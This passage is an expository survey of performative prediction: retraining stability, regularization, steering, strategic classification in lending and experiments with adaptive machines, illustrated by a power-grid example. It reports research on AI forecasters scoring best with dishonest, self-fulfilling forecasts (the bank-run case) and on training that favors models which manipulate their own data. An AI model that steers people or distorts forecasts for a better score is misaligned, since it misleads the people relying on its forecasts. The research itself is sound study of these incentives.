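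Taking the mean works because the curvature of the loss outweighs the differences between the data the various models produce. Above 1, the curvature may be too weak to do so. If the mean were always stable, the method would give a fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. In the threshold example, the mean is a single number close to 20 percent, and when the screens show that number, the line overloads in either 30 or 5 percent of the hours.

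The method requires a convex loss. Without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the parameters of a neural network. The method also assumes that people respond to a given model in the same way throughout the search. In a control room, another problem is that the trial models are tested on a working power line. At b = −1.2, the second trial model shows a risk of 7.5 percent, and the line overloads in 21 percent of the hours until the engineers replace that model.

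### Damping the feedback with a penalty

Hardt's paper from July 2026 keeps plain retraining and changes the loss. For each case, it adds a penalty that grows with the size of the prediction:

(p − y)² + δp², with δ ≥ 0.

If the log shows an overload rate r, the average of this loss is lowest at p = r/(1 + δ), so the penalty makes every new model predict less than the log shows. Substituting r = s + b·p gives the update rule for the prediction p_t of the model in round t:

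p_{t+1} = (s + b·p_t)/(1 + δ).

The predictions have a fixed point at s/(1 + δ − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. In the basic theorem, the penalty raises the curvature γ from 2 to 2(1 + δ), which lowers ρ.

Practitioners call such a penalty regularization and normally use it to keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in a small dataset. Here it would help even with unlimited data, because it damps the feedback.

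With b = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the update rule becomes p_{t+1} = 0.2 − 0.8·p_t. The first model, which the engineers fit to the log from before the screens, predicts 0.20. The next ones predict 0.04, 0.168, 0.066 and 0.148, and the predictions settle at 0.30/2.7, or about 0.111. At that prediction the line overloads in 16.7 percent of the hours. The damped model predicts only two thirds of the actual risk, and retraining will not correct this because the penalty itself causes the shortfall. Without the penalty, the stable prediction and the overload rate would both be 13.6 percent. The penalty ends the cycling, but it leaves the operators with too little warning, and the line overloads in about 3 more hours out of every 100 than it would at the undamped stable point.

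The cost depends on the size of the penalty. At b = −1.2, any δ above 0.2 makes retraining converge:

| Penalty δ | Error left after each retraining | Prediction it settles at | Overload rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 0.122 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| 2.4 | 35% | 0.065 | 0.222 |

Engineers who don't know b would probably choose a large penalty to be safe. In a control room, too large a penalty is more dangerous than too small a one, because a heavily damped model settles quickly and looks dependable while its predictions omit most of the risk. If the engineers can estimate b from successive models, they can undo the shrinkage once retraining has settled. Multiplying 0.111 by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b), here 2.7/2.2, gives the undamped stable prediction of 0.136. They would then have to stop the penalized retraining, because it would lower the prediction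 again.

For self-fulfilling predictions, the penalty can do much more good than harm. Suppose viewers would watch two videos for 3 and 2 minutes on their merits, and b = 1.2 because the site promotes whatever it expects people to watch. Without a penalty, the predictions for the first video rise from 3 to 6.6 to 10.9 minutes and keep growing as long as the formula holds. With δ = 1, they settle at 3.75 minutes for the first video and 2.5 for the second. People watch for twice as long as predicted, but the ratio is still 3 to 2, as on the merits. Hardt's title refers to this result. Retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, meaning the relative sizes of its values across cases, even when the model's influence is larger than the signal.

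A site that only needs a ranking can skip the penalty and instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proved that for positive feedback of any strength, the predictions then approach the direction of the signal, unless they start exactly opposite to it. If the signal has a weight of 10 percent and the model's influence 90 percent, about 22 retrainings reduce the error in direction tenfold. Rescaling wouldn't suit the control room, whose operators need to know the actual risk. Strong negative feedback could also reverse the ranking at each retraining.

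The same reasoning applies to language models that learn partly from their own output. If 10 percent of the training data in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human text shrinks by 10 percent per round, with no penalty. If the developers instead keep all earlier data and only 10 percent of each addition is human text, the distance shrinks far more slowly, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Old data stabilized the control room because successive errors had opposite signs, but the language model's errors all point the same way, so old data preserve them.

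Hardt's formulas also hold, with a suitable loss, if the feedback acts on the log-odds of an overload instead of following the straight line used in the control room. Using log-odds keeps the rate between 0 and 1 without a cutoff. If s and b vary with the seasons and the penalty is large enough throughout, the predictions settle into a repeating yearly pattern instead of a single value.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn against simply adding regularization until ρ falls below 1, because this can eliminate the equilibria that mattered. Hardt's result shows that if the feedback is equally strong in every case, all predictions shrink by the same factor and keep their order. On real power lines, the strength of the feedback would differ. Suppose a second line has a stable signal of 0.20 and operators can do nothing about it, so its b is 0. With δ = 0.5, the model settles at 0.133 for this line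 and 0.111 for the first one. The first line now looks safer, although without the operators' interventions it would overload in 30 percent of the hours and the second in only 20 percent.

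## Is a stable model a good model?

A stable model does better than any other on the data that its own deployment produces. That leaves open how the others would have done on the data they would have produced. The first result on this question was reassuring. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that with a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one:

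‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

The sensitivity ε and the curvature γ are the same as in the theorem on retraining. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss of any given model by at most Ld. The bound holds even if ρ is above 1 or there are several stable models.

To see why, let d now be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. Once deployed, the optimal model has a loss no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the original gap. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

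If people hardly react to the model, ε is small and engineers lose little by retraining until the model is stable. If people react more strongly, the bound may be useless. In the control room with b = −0.8, ε is 0.8 and γ is 2. L is 1, because changing an outcome from 0 to 1 changes the squared error by 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. The bound is therefore 0.8. But the overload rate reaches zero at a prediction of 0.375, and its formula only covers predictions from 0 to that point, so any two predictions are at most 0.375 apart.

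### Retraining toward the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1. Deploying it makes every data point z equal to εθ, and the loss is (γ/2)θ² − βθz. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the feedback ratio ρ is 0.75, so retraining is sure to converge. For given data z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, 0.56 and then 0.42, and it approaches 0, the only stable model.

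Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives the performative risk, −0.25θ². This is 0 at the stable model and −0.25 at either end of the range, so the stable model is the worst one and every retraining makes performance worse. The engineers couldn't tell this from a single log. On the data that the first model produced, replacing 1 with 0.75 appears to lower the loss from −0.250 to −0.281, but once 0.75 is in use, the data change and the loss is −0.141. The distance bound of 1.5 excludes no model, because every model in the range is within 1 of the stable one. With a wider range, the gap in performance can be arbitrarily large.

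This loss equals (z − θ)²/2 − z²/2. The first term is half the ordinary squared error, and the second is a bonus for data far from zero. The bonus doesn't contain θ, so retraining takes the same steps as it would with squared error alone. With squared error alone, the stable model would be the best one, because it makes no error. In this example, the bonus determines whether the stable model is best or worst, but it doesn't affect where retraining ends up.

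Miller and colleagues also found that the performative risk is convex if the feedback ratio ρ is at most one half and the data respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way. This threshold is half the limit below which retraining converges. When the risk is convex, engineers can find the optimum by making small changes to the model that lower the risk. Between one half and 1, retraining still converges, but the performative risk may peak at the stable model. For some kinds of response, though, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is. Farina and Perdomo call it an open question which conditions on people's responses would make stable models optimal.

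### Learning and steering

Comparing a new model θ with the model φ now in use, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on the current data, and lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the way deploying the new model changes the data, and lowering it is steering. Retraining minimizes only the first part, whereas the performatively optimal model minimizes the sum of both.

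In the control room, if the line overloads at a rate r while the screens show p, the average squared error is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². With r = 0.30 − 0.8p, this becomes

PR(p) = 0.30 − 1.4p + 2.6p²,

which is lowest at p = 1.4/5.2, or about 0.269.

| Model | Risk on the screens | Overload rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| Optimal | 0.269 | 0.085 | 0.112 |
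| Prevents every overload | 0.375 | 0 | 0.141 |

The optimal model over-warns, showing more than three times the actual risk, yet its average error is lower than that of the stable model, whose prediction matches the overload rate exactly. The squared error has two parts. The gap between the prediction and the overload rate adds (p − r)², and the uncertainty of a yes/no outcome adds r(1 − r), which is greatest when the line overloads in half the hours. The stable model has no gap, so its error of 0.139 comes entirely from uncertainty. The optimal model's gap adds 0.034, but over-warning makes overloads so rare that uncertainty adds only 0.077.

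The optimal model's prediction of 0.269 would have an error of 0.149 on the log that the stable model produced, so it fits that log worse than the stable model does. Steering, the change in behavior that the prediction causes, then lowers the error by 0.038. If the engineers deployed the optimal model and retrained as usual, the new log would show overloads in 8.5 percent of the hours, and the next model would predict 0.085. To keep the optimal model, they would have to ignore a log showing far fewer overloads than it predicts.

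Engineers can usually improve on a stable model by slightly changing its prediction to shift the data. Because the stable model already minimizes loss on its own data, a small change barely worsens its fit to that data, while the shift in the data is proportional to the change. Raising the stable prediction by one percentage point lowers the control room's average error by about 0.005. A small change fails to help only if the shift in the data happens to leave the loss the same.

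The stable model and the optimal model differ here because the engineers score each prediction against a single yes/no outcome. If they instead compared the model's prediction with the overload rate over a whole month, the stable model would have zero error and would therefore be optimal. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied forecasts that could match the outcome exactly in this way, so their stable forecasts were also optimal. But under monthly scoring, a model could get a perfect score by predicting the same average risk for calm and stormy hours, and operators need to know which hours are dangerous.

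The engineers need more than one log to find the optimum, because they have to know how the data would change with the model. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map from data produced under several models, and then minimizing the performative risk that this estimate implies. In the control room, two logs would be enough if the response is linear. The screens showed 0.30 and then 0.06, and the line overloaded in 6 and then 25.2 percent of the hours, which gives b = −0.8 and s = 0.30. If the response isn't linear, the calculated optimum will be inaccurate.

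### Exaggeration in self-fulfilling predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling case with a biased coin. A feature X, which is either 1 or −1, shows which way the coin leans. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The coin leans by μ on its own and by another εθ because of the prediction. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

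With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25. When X is 1, this model predicts heads with a probability of 75 percent, and heads come up 75 percent of the time. With the optimal θ of 0.333, the model predicts 83.3 percent, and heads come up 76.7 percent of the time. When X is −1, it predicts 16.7 percent, and heads come up 23.3 percent of the time. The optimal model's exaggerated predictions push each coin further in the direction it already leans, which makes the result easier to predict. This reduces the average squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.

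The sign of the feedback did not affect the guarantee for retraining, but it does affect the shape of the performative risk. In the control room's formula, the risk curve has curvature 2(1 − 2b), so negative feedback makes it steeper and positive feedback makes it flatter. Once b is above one half, the curve turns over, and a forecaster would get the lowest error by predicting a value at one end of the range.

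Perdomo built an example of this in 2025, in which the forecast almost exactly sets an event's probability. The probability is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is at most 50 percent, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly above it is right on average, and any test that varies smoothly with the prediction would show little wrong with the forecasts. But the event is then about as uncertain as a coin toss, and the squared error is 0.25, the worst in this example. A forecaster who always predicts 0, or always predicts 100 percent, has an error of only 0.01, because the outcome is then almost certain.

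### Whose interest does the optimum serve?

Suppose the event in Perdomo's example is a student's graduation. If the model predicted failure for everyone, 1 percent of the students would graduate, and if it predicted success for everyone, 99 percent would. The two predictions would be equally accurate, because squared error can be low whenever the outcome is nearly certain, whether students graduate or fail.

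In the control room, the optimum is good for safety because it halves the overload rate, but it wouldn't be on a line that usually overloads. Suppose another line has a stable signal of 0.90 and operators can do less about it, so that b is −0.4. The stable prediction is 0.643. The optimal one is 0.611, and the line then overloads in 65.6 percent of hours. The optimal model gives too little warning because overloads are already the likelier outcome, and allowing more of them makes the hours easier to predict. It causes about one more overload per 100 hours than the stable model.

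Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with higher stakes. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's response curve, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent each match the probability of a run that results from publishing them. Retraining settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts above. The lowest squared error comes instead from predicting a run with certainty, which makes the probability of a run 94.6 percent. The error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the forecast of 10 percent.

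Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once it is published. They proved that when forecasts influence outcomes, no proper scoring rule rewards honesty in every case, although such rules, which include squared error, do reward it when forecasts have no influence. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the chance that an honest forecast scores best is zero, leaving aside forecasts at the very edge of the range. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it led to. For yes/no events, a specially designed rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small, but accuracy then counts for exponentially more in some parts of the range than in others. No rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily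 small when there are three or more outcomes.

They therefore prefer procedures that lead to stable forecasts, such as retraining. A stable forecast is honest, and if there are several, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches, so nobody picks the one that is easiest to get right. The result can still be harmful, because retraining from the wrong starting point can end at a forecast of a 90 percent chance of a bank run.

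The case for minimizing performative risk is strongest when people deploy a model in order to change outcomes. Perdomo argues that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. Someone then has to decide which outcomes to aim for, and can choose a loss that rewards a particular one, such as graduation, instead of accuracy. If the control room's engineers chose a loss that only counted overloads, they would show 0.375 and prevent all of them. The number would then work as an alarm setting, and harms left out of the loss, such as those from needless interventions, would have no effect on it. Operators who mistook it for a forecast would think the line far more dangerous than it is.

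### How much there is to gain

A company can steer people only as far as they react to its model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average of dist(z, z_f),

where z is a person's data now and z_f is what the data would be if the company took action f. Hardt and colleagues proved that ordinary training on current data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk, so a company without performative power has nothing to gain from steering. For larger values of P, the bound can be very loose. In the control room, the biggest change from the stable point would be to bring the overload rate from 0.167 down to 0. P is then 0.167 and the bound is 0.67, while the actual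 gain from steering is 0.027.

Their main example is a video platform that earns more when it better predicts what people will watch. It could improve its predictions by learning viewers' tastes, or by rewarding creators for making all their videos alike, so that the audience for each one becomes easier to predict. The second method works only if creators depend on the platform enough to go along with it.

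Competition weakens the incentive. Hardt and colleagues consider many companies with equal shares of the influence, each minimizing its own performative risk. As the number of companies grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable model. If the companies collude, they choose an optimal model, as a monopoly would. Suppose the operators in the control room consulted one of several rival models at random each hour, and each vendor minimized its error over all hours. A single vendor would predict 0.269. Two would each predict 0.227, ten would each predict 0.181, and with more vendors the prediction would approach the stable 0.167.

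### Steering that nobody intended

Engineers who retrain on logs may not intend to steer anyone, but the way they choose between models can favor models that do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a model that predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other predictable, even though the loss function hadn't changed.

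Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where readers' interests moved toward the articles they saw and dissatisfied readers left. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and also changed readers' interests more. Among learners above 60 percent accuracy, it caused more drift even when accuracy was the same. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result is evidence about what this kind of selection favors, but only weak evidence about real readers. They don't regard all such shifts as bad. For example, drivers want a collision alarm to make its own predictions false by helping them avoid the crash.

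The control room could run into the same problem without an unusual training method. Suppose the engineers try two models on similar lines for a few months and keep the one with the lower error in live use. They would keep a prediction of 0.269 over one of 0.167, without knowing the distribution map or meaning to over-warn. Hardt and colleagues list such live comparisons, known as A/B tests, as one way to minimize performative risk. A team that retrains on logs and also selects on live results is therefore pulling its model toward two different points.

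Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's steering went to the next one. Rotation mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. It wouldn't help in the control room, where a warning changes the outcome within the hour and the model that gave it benefits immediately.

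## What changes when people respond strategically?

The people in the examples so far only react to predictions, but loan applicants often try to get a particular one. If they learn that a bank's model favors people with several credit cards, some will sign up for more cards before they apply. A strategic response is a deliberate change in behavior to get a better result from the model. Strategic classification is the study of models that classify people who respond this way.

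Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer worked on the problem in 2011, and Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters introduced it under its present name in 2016. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys the research that followed, most of which assumes the same order of moves. The bank publishes its model θ. An applicant with features x then changes them to the x′ that maximizes

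benefit(x′, θ) − cost(x, x′),

and the bank classifies the applicant by x′. This x′ is the applicant's best response. The bank looks for the model with the lowest loss after everyone has responded. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome of a game in which one side commits first, foreseeing the other's best reply.

Perdomo and colleagues observe that this equilibrium is the performative optimum, because the loss after everyone has responded is the performative risk. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) relates stable models to Nash equilibria instead, because a bank that only retrains ignores that a different model would have led to different features.

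Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff. Applicants with an original score of 650 or more would repay, and the others wouldn't. All applicants can raise their scores by cosmetic means, and the loan is worth the trouble of gaining up to 50 points. If the cutoff is 650, everyone with an original score of at least 600 gets a loan. If it is 700, only the creditworthy applicants do, so the bank makes no mistakes. This outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium. But creditworthy applicants with original scores from 650 to 699 have to inflate their scores to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. Researchers use the term "social burden" for the average effort that deserving people must make to be accepted.

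### Best responses in the loan simulation

Perdomo and colleagues built their loan simulation from real credit records. The simulated applicants want a low predicted risk. Their benefit is −θ·x′, where θ·x′ is the model's risk score, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Changing the features costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. To find the best response, set the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero:

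−θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, so x′ = x − εθ.

Applicants can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not their age. If one of the features they can change has a weight of 0.1 and ε is 2, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.2. These changes don't affect who defaults.

When the model's weights change, each applicant's features change by at most ε times as much, so ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If applicants can change their features easily, ε is large and the feedback is strong.

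Full retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. The simulation tests the theory of retraining but gives no evidence about real applicants, because the researchers programmed the applicants' responses.

### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who opens more credit cards gets a better rating from the model without becoming more creditworthy, while one who pays off old debts becomes a better risk. Podimata calls the first response gaming and the second improvement. Improvement involves changing a feature that causes the outcome, so the outcome changes too, whereas gaming involves changing a proxy, which is only correlated with good outcomes in the data.

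The loan simulation contains only gaming, because the features change without changing the outcomes. In the control room, the operators' interventions are real improvements. They lower the overload rate itself, so the feedback appears in the formula for the outcome. Operators could game the model if it relied on something they typed in, such as the expected load. Entering too low a figure would clear the warning but leave the line just as close to its limit. The next log would contain many overloads at low entered loads, and the retrained model would give the entered load less weight, even for shifts that had reported it honestly.

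A bank would like to discourage gaming and reward improvement, but it can't tell from its log which changes in a borrower's features are gaming and which are improvement. The log might show that people with long-standing accounts default less, but that doesn't mean keeping an account open makes anyone more likely to repay. As Podimata reports, John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards only improvement amounts to working out what causes the outcome. More retraining on the same kind of data doesn't solve that problem.

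### How precisely do people respond?

In the standard model, everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. If the rule is a cutoff, nobody would raise their score but stop short of it, because the effort would bring no benefit, and nobody would raise their score further than the cutoff. Scores should therefore pile up exactly at the cutoff, with a gap below it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for bunching at cutoffs in earlier studies and mostly didn't find it. In 2003, American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, but the distribution of scores in a dataset from that year was smooth from 300 to 850. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to be rounded up, yet the distribution of ratings showed no significant jump at the rounding points.

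School exam scores in New York did show a jump at the pass mark. Before reforms in 2012, the teachers who graded the exams knew the exact rule and had full control over the scores, and they raised scores to just above the mark. The jump disappeared after the reforms removed most of that control, although students still had an incentive to pass. Control-room staff who know an alarm threshold and enter the data themselves might resemble the teachers more than the students.

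The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues. They built an app that imitated digital lending and paid participants if its formula predicted that they had a high income. When participants could see the formula's weights, they tended to change their behavior in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts. When they couldn't see the weights, they often did not.

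Podimata cites work by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showing that keeping the model secret can raise the bank's error as well as lower it. If applicants know the rule, the bank can at least predict how they will respond.

Imperfect responses also change what retraining does. Suppose that, in the invented bank example, equal numbers of people have each score and the bank eventually learns who would have repaid, including those it rejected. It starts with a cutoff of 650. Applicants with scores from 600 to 649 raise them to exactly 650, so most of the people now at 650 wouldn't repay, and the retrained model sets the cutoff at 651. This repeats, raising the cutoff one point at a time until it reaches 675. The people at that cutoff have original scores from 625 to 675, and slightly more than half of them would repay. Nobody now has a score between 625 and 674, so no other cutoff fits the data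 better and retraining stops.

If 10 percent of applicants never respond, the cutoff rises only to 674. The data then include creditworthy people between 650 and 673 who didn't raise their scores. The bank can admit them by lowering the cutoff to 650, which is now the best fit. The other applicants respond to the lower cutoff, and it starts creeping up again. If only 1 percent never respond, the cutoff reaches 675 before it falls back.

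Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for a general class of such problems, a stable cutoff exists if everyone responds perfectly, but not if any randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, never responds. In that case, retraining oscillates. The stability result therefore isn't much use for predicting what a real bank would see, because it depends on everyone behaving as assumed.

Assuming perfect responses also changes the optimal cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, perfect responses lead to the strictest optimal cutoff of any plausible kind of response, and so to the highest social burden. In the example, if 60 percent of applicants don't respond, the best cutoff is 650. A bank that assumed perfect responses would still choose 700, which makes 50 percent more mistakes and forces the 40 percent who do respond to inflate their scores.

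An alternative is the noisy response model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some people overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, so the pile-up spreads out and the data change smoothly with the model. This guarantees that a cutoff exists that is at least locally stable, even if some people don't respond at all. The straight line in the control room depends on similar averaging. Human imprecision makes retraining better behaved here, though retraining isn't guaranteed to reach the stable cutoff.

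### Who leads?

Most work on strategic classification also assumes that people adapt to a new model immediately, so the bank always moves first. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides adapt gradually. In their model, the faster side updates many times between the slower side's moves, so it nearly reaches its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore does best by choosing moves with that response in mind, which makes it the leader and the faster side the follower.

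Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week. Spammers then need messages that will get through even after the filter has adapted to them. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

One might expect each side to want to lead, but Zrnic and colleagues found cases in which both are better off if the people lead. A small version of their example has one feature, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and an outcome equal to the feature. The model predicts θ times the feature. People want high predictions and can all raise the feature by up to 2. If they raise it by m, the model's average loss, half the squared error, is

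½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²],

which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + m²). The more people inflate the feature, the less weight a retrained model gives it.

If the engineers lead, people take θ as given and raise the feature by the full 2. The engineers foresee this and choose θ = 0.2. Their loss is 0.4, and people's predicted outcome rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the people lead, they consider that raising the feature lowers θ. Raising it by m gains them m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. The engineers then choose θ = 0.5. Their loss falls to 0.25, and people gain 0.5 while raising the feature half as much.

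This example depends heavily on the model having no constant term. With one, the model could subtract an increase that everyone shares, and gaming would do it no harm. But in a second example, a logistic regression, only the people who deserve rejection can change their features, so no constant could cancel the shift. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse in this example when the people lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better in some settings, while in others the order made no difference.

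In the control room, the order can also matter in the opposite way. Suppose managers give operators credit for cutting the overload rate, and more credit when the screens show a high risk. If operators cut the rate by a, they receive credit of p·a, and the effort costs them a²/1.6. Their best response is a = 0.8p, by the same derivation as in the loan simulation. The overload rate is then 0.30 − 0.8p, so a feedback strength of −0.8 can come from operators who care only about their credit.

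Now suppose the engineers retrain every night while the operators change their habits over months. The operators lead, and they learn that the screens soon show whatever overload rate they produce, so p = 0.30 − a. Each overload they prevent reduces the credit they get for preventing the next one. Their net credit, (0.30 − a)a − a²/1.6, is highest at a = 0.092, so they prevent fewer overloads than before.

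| Who leads | Risk on the screens | Overload rate | Average squared error | Operators' net credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the stable point) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| Engineers | 0.269 | 0.085 | 0.112 | 0.029 |
| Operators | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.165 | 0.014 |

With this invented incentive, both sides do best when the engineers lead. Nightly retraining gives the operators a reason to let the line overload more often, even though it looks like good practice. To lead, the engineers would have to keep each model in place until the operators had adapted to it, then use its performance after that point to choose the next one.

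### Three experiments with people

These results assume that people work out, or at least learn, how a model will react to them. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three online experiments, with 20 different people in each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position h and on a number m that the machine controlled and the participants couldn't see. The two sides had different costs:

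person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

Chasnov and colleagues chose these formulas so that different ways of playing would end in clearly different places:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
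| Equilibrium of correct mutual expectations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m by gradient descent on its own cost, at one of seven speeds. For any h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. At the slowest setting, m stayed at −0.2, and the person's best reply to that is also −0.2. At the fastest setting, the machine set m to the cursor's position 60 times a second. Substituting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

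The participants' typical positions moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine got faster. They didn't differ significantly from the Nash prediction at the slowest setting (P = 0.20) or from the Stackelberg prediction at the fastest (P = 0.49), and in each case they were far from the other equilibrium. Moving from the predicted Nash point to the predicted Stackelberg point lowers the person's cost by 44 percent and leaves the machine's cost the same.

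This agrees with Zrnic and colleagues, since the fast machine became the follower. People didn't need a theory of the machine to lead it. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who tries a small movement, lets the machine react, and checks whether the bar has shrunk. In the two extreme settings, however, participants only had to find the lowest point of a fixed curve, because the machine either stood still or copied the cursor.

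In the second experiment, the machine chose its action m in response to the person's action h, using the rule m = Lh + ℓ, and updated the rule over ten rounds. In each round, it ran pairs of trials that differed only in the constant ℓ and compared where people put the cursor to estimate how h changed with m. It then switched to the slope L that would be best if people kept responding the same way. Each new rule changed people's best response, so the machine estimated it again in the next round.

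In theory, this process settles where each side's expectation of the other is correct, with L rising from 1 to about 1.35. The slopes matched that prediction within statistical error, but people's positions moved only part of the way and still differed from it at the end (P = 0.02). The change was good for the people and bad for the machine, whose predicted cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine estimated people's response fairly accurately but wrongly treated it as fixed. Repeated retraining makes the same mistake with the latest data.

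**A machine that tried out rules.** The third machine didn't estimate people's responses. It ran pairs of trials with slightly different slopes L, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope in the cheaper direction. People's best response to the rule m = Lh is

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75),

which is 0 when L = 5/11. With that slope, a person who makes the bar as small as possible puts the cursor exactly where the machine's cost is zero.

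After ten rounds, the cursor positions, the machine's actions and its cost no longer differed significantly from the machine's optimum, with P values of 0.06 or 0.07. The slopes still did (P = 0.01), so the process hadn't quite finished. At the optimum, the person's cost is 0.096, 20 percent more than when the person leads a fast machine but a third less than at the Nash equilibrium. The machine steered people by choosing the rule they responded to, even though they kept choosing well under that rule. A/B tests can steer people in much the same way.

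The evidence for this third result is weaker than one would expect from the stated 20 participants. In a test of this kind, the t statistic should equal the effect size times the square root of the number of observations. The reported t values are only about three times the effect sizes, which fits nine or ten observations. However, Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a different starting slope, with nine different machine optima, and with cost functions of another form.

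The method could also help people if designers gave the machine a cost function that reflected the person's interests, such as the energy someone uses to walk in a powered exoskeleton. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, 2026), from the same research group, describes an experiment with 80 people on a harder version of this task, in which the machine has to help a person while observing only their actions, not their costs or preferences.

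### From a cursor to a control room

The game that Chasnov and colleagues studied (*Scientific Reports*, August 2025) is very simple. Each side controls a single number. Participants saw the result of every movement at once, and trials of 20 or 40 seconds gave them time to try the whole width of the screen. They received $2 regardless of how well they did. Operators, by contrast, choose among many actions and may wait hours to see an effect, but they also have years of experience and talk to their colleagues. Because of these differences, they might learn the machine's rule much more slowly or much faster than the participants did.

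Isa (2024) simulated a larger game, in which the person chose 64 numbers and the machine chose 128. Play again shifted from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster. This suggests the mathematics carries over to larger games. However, the simulated person followed a programmed learning rule, and real people may not be able to search 64 dimensions by trial and error.

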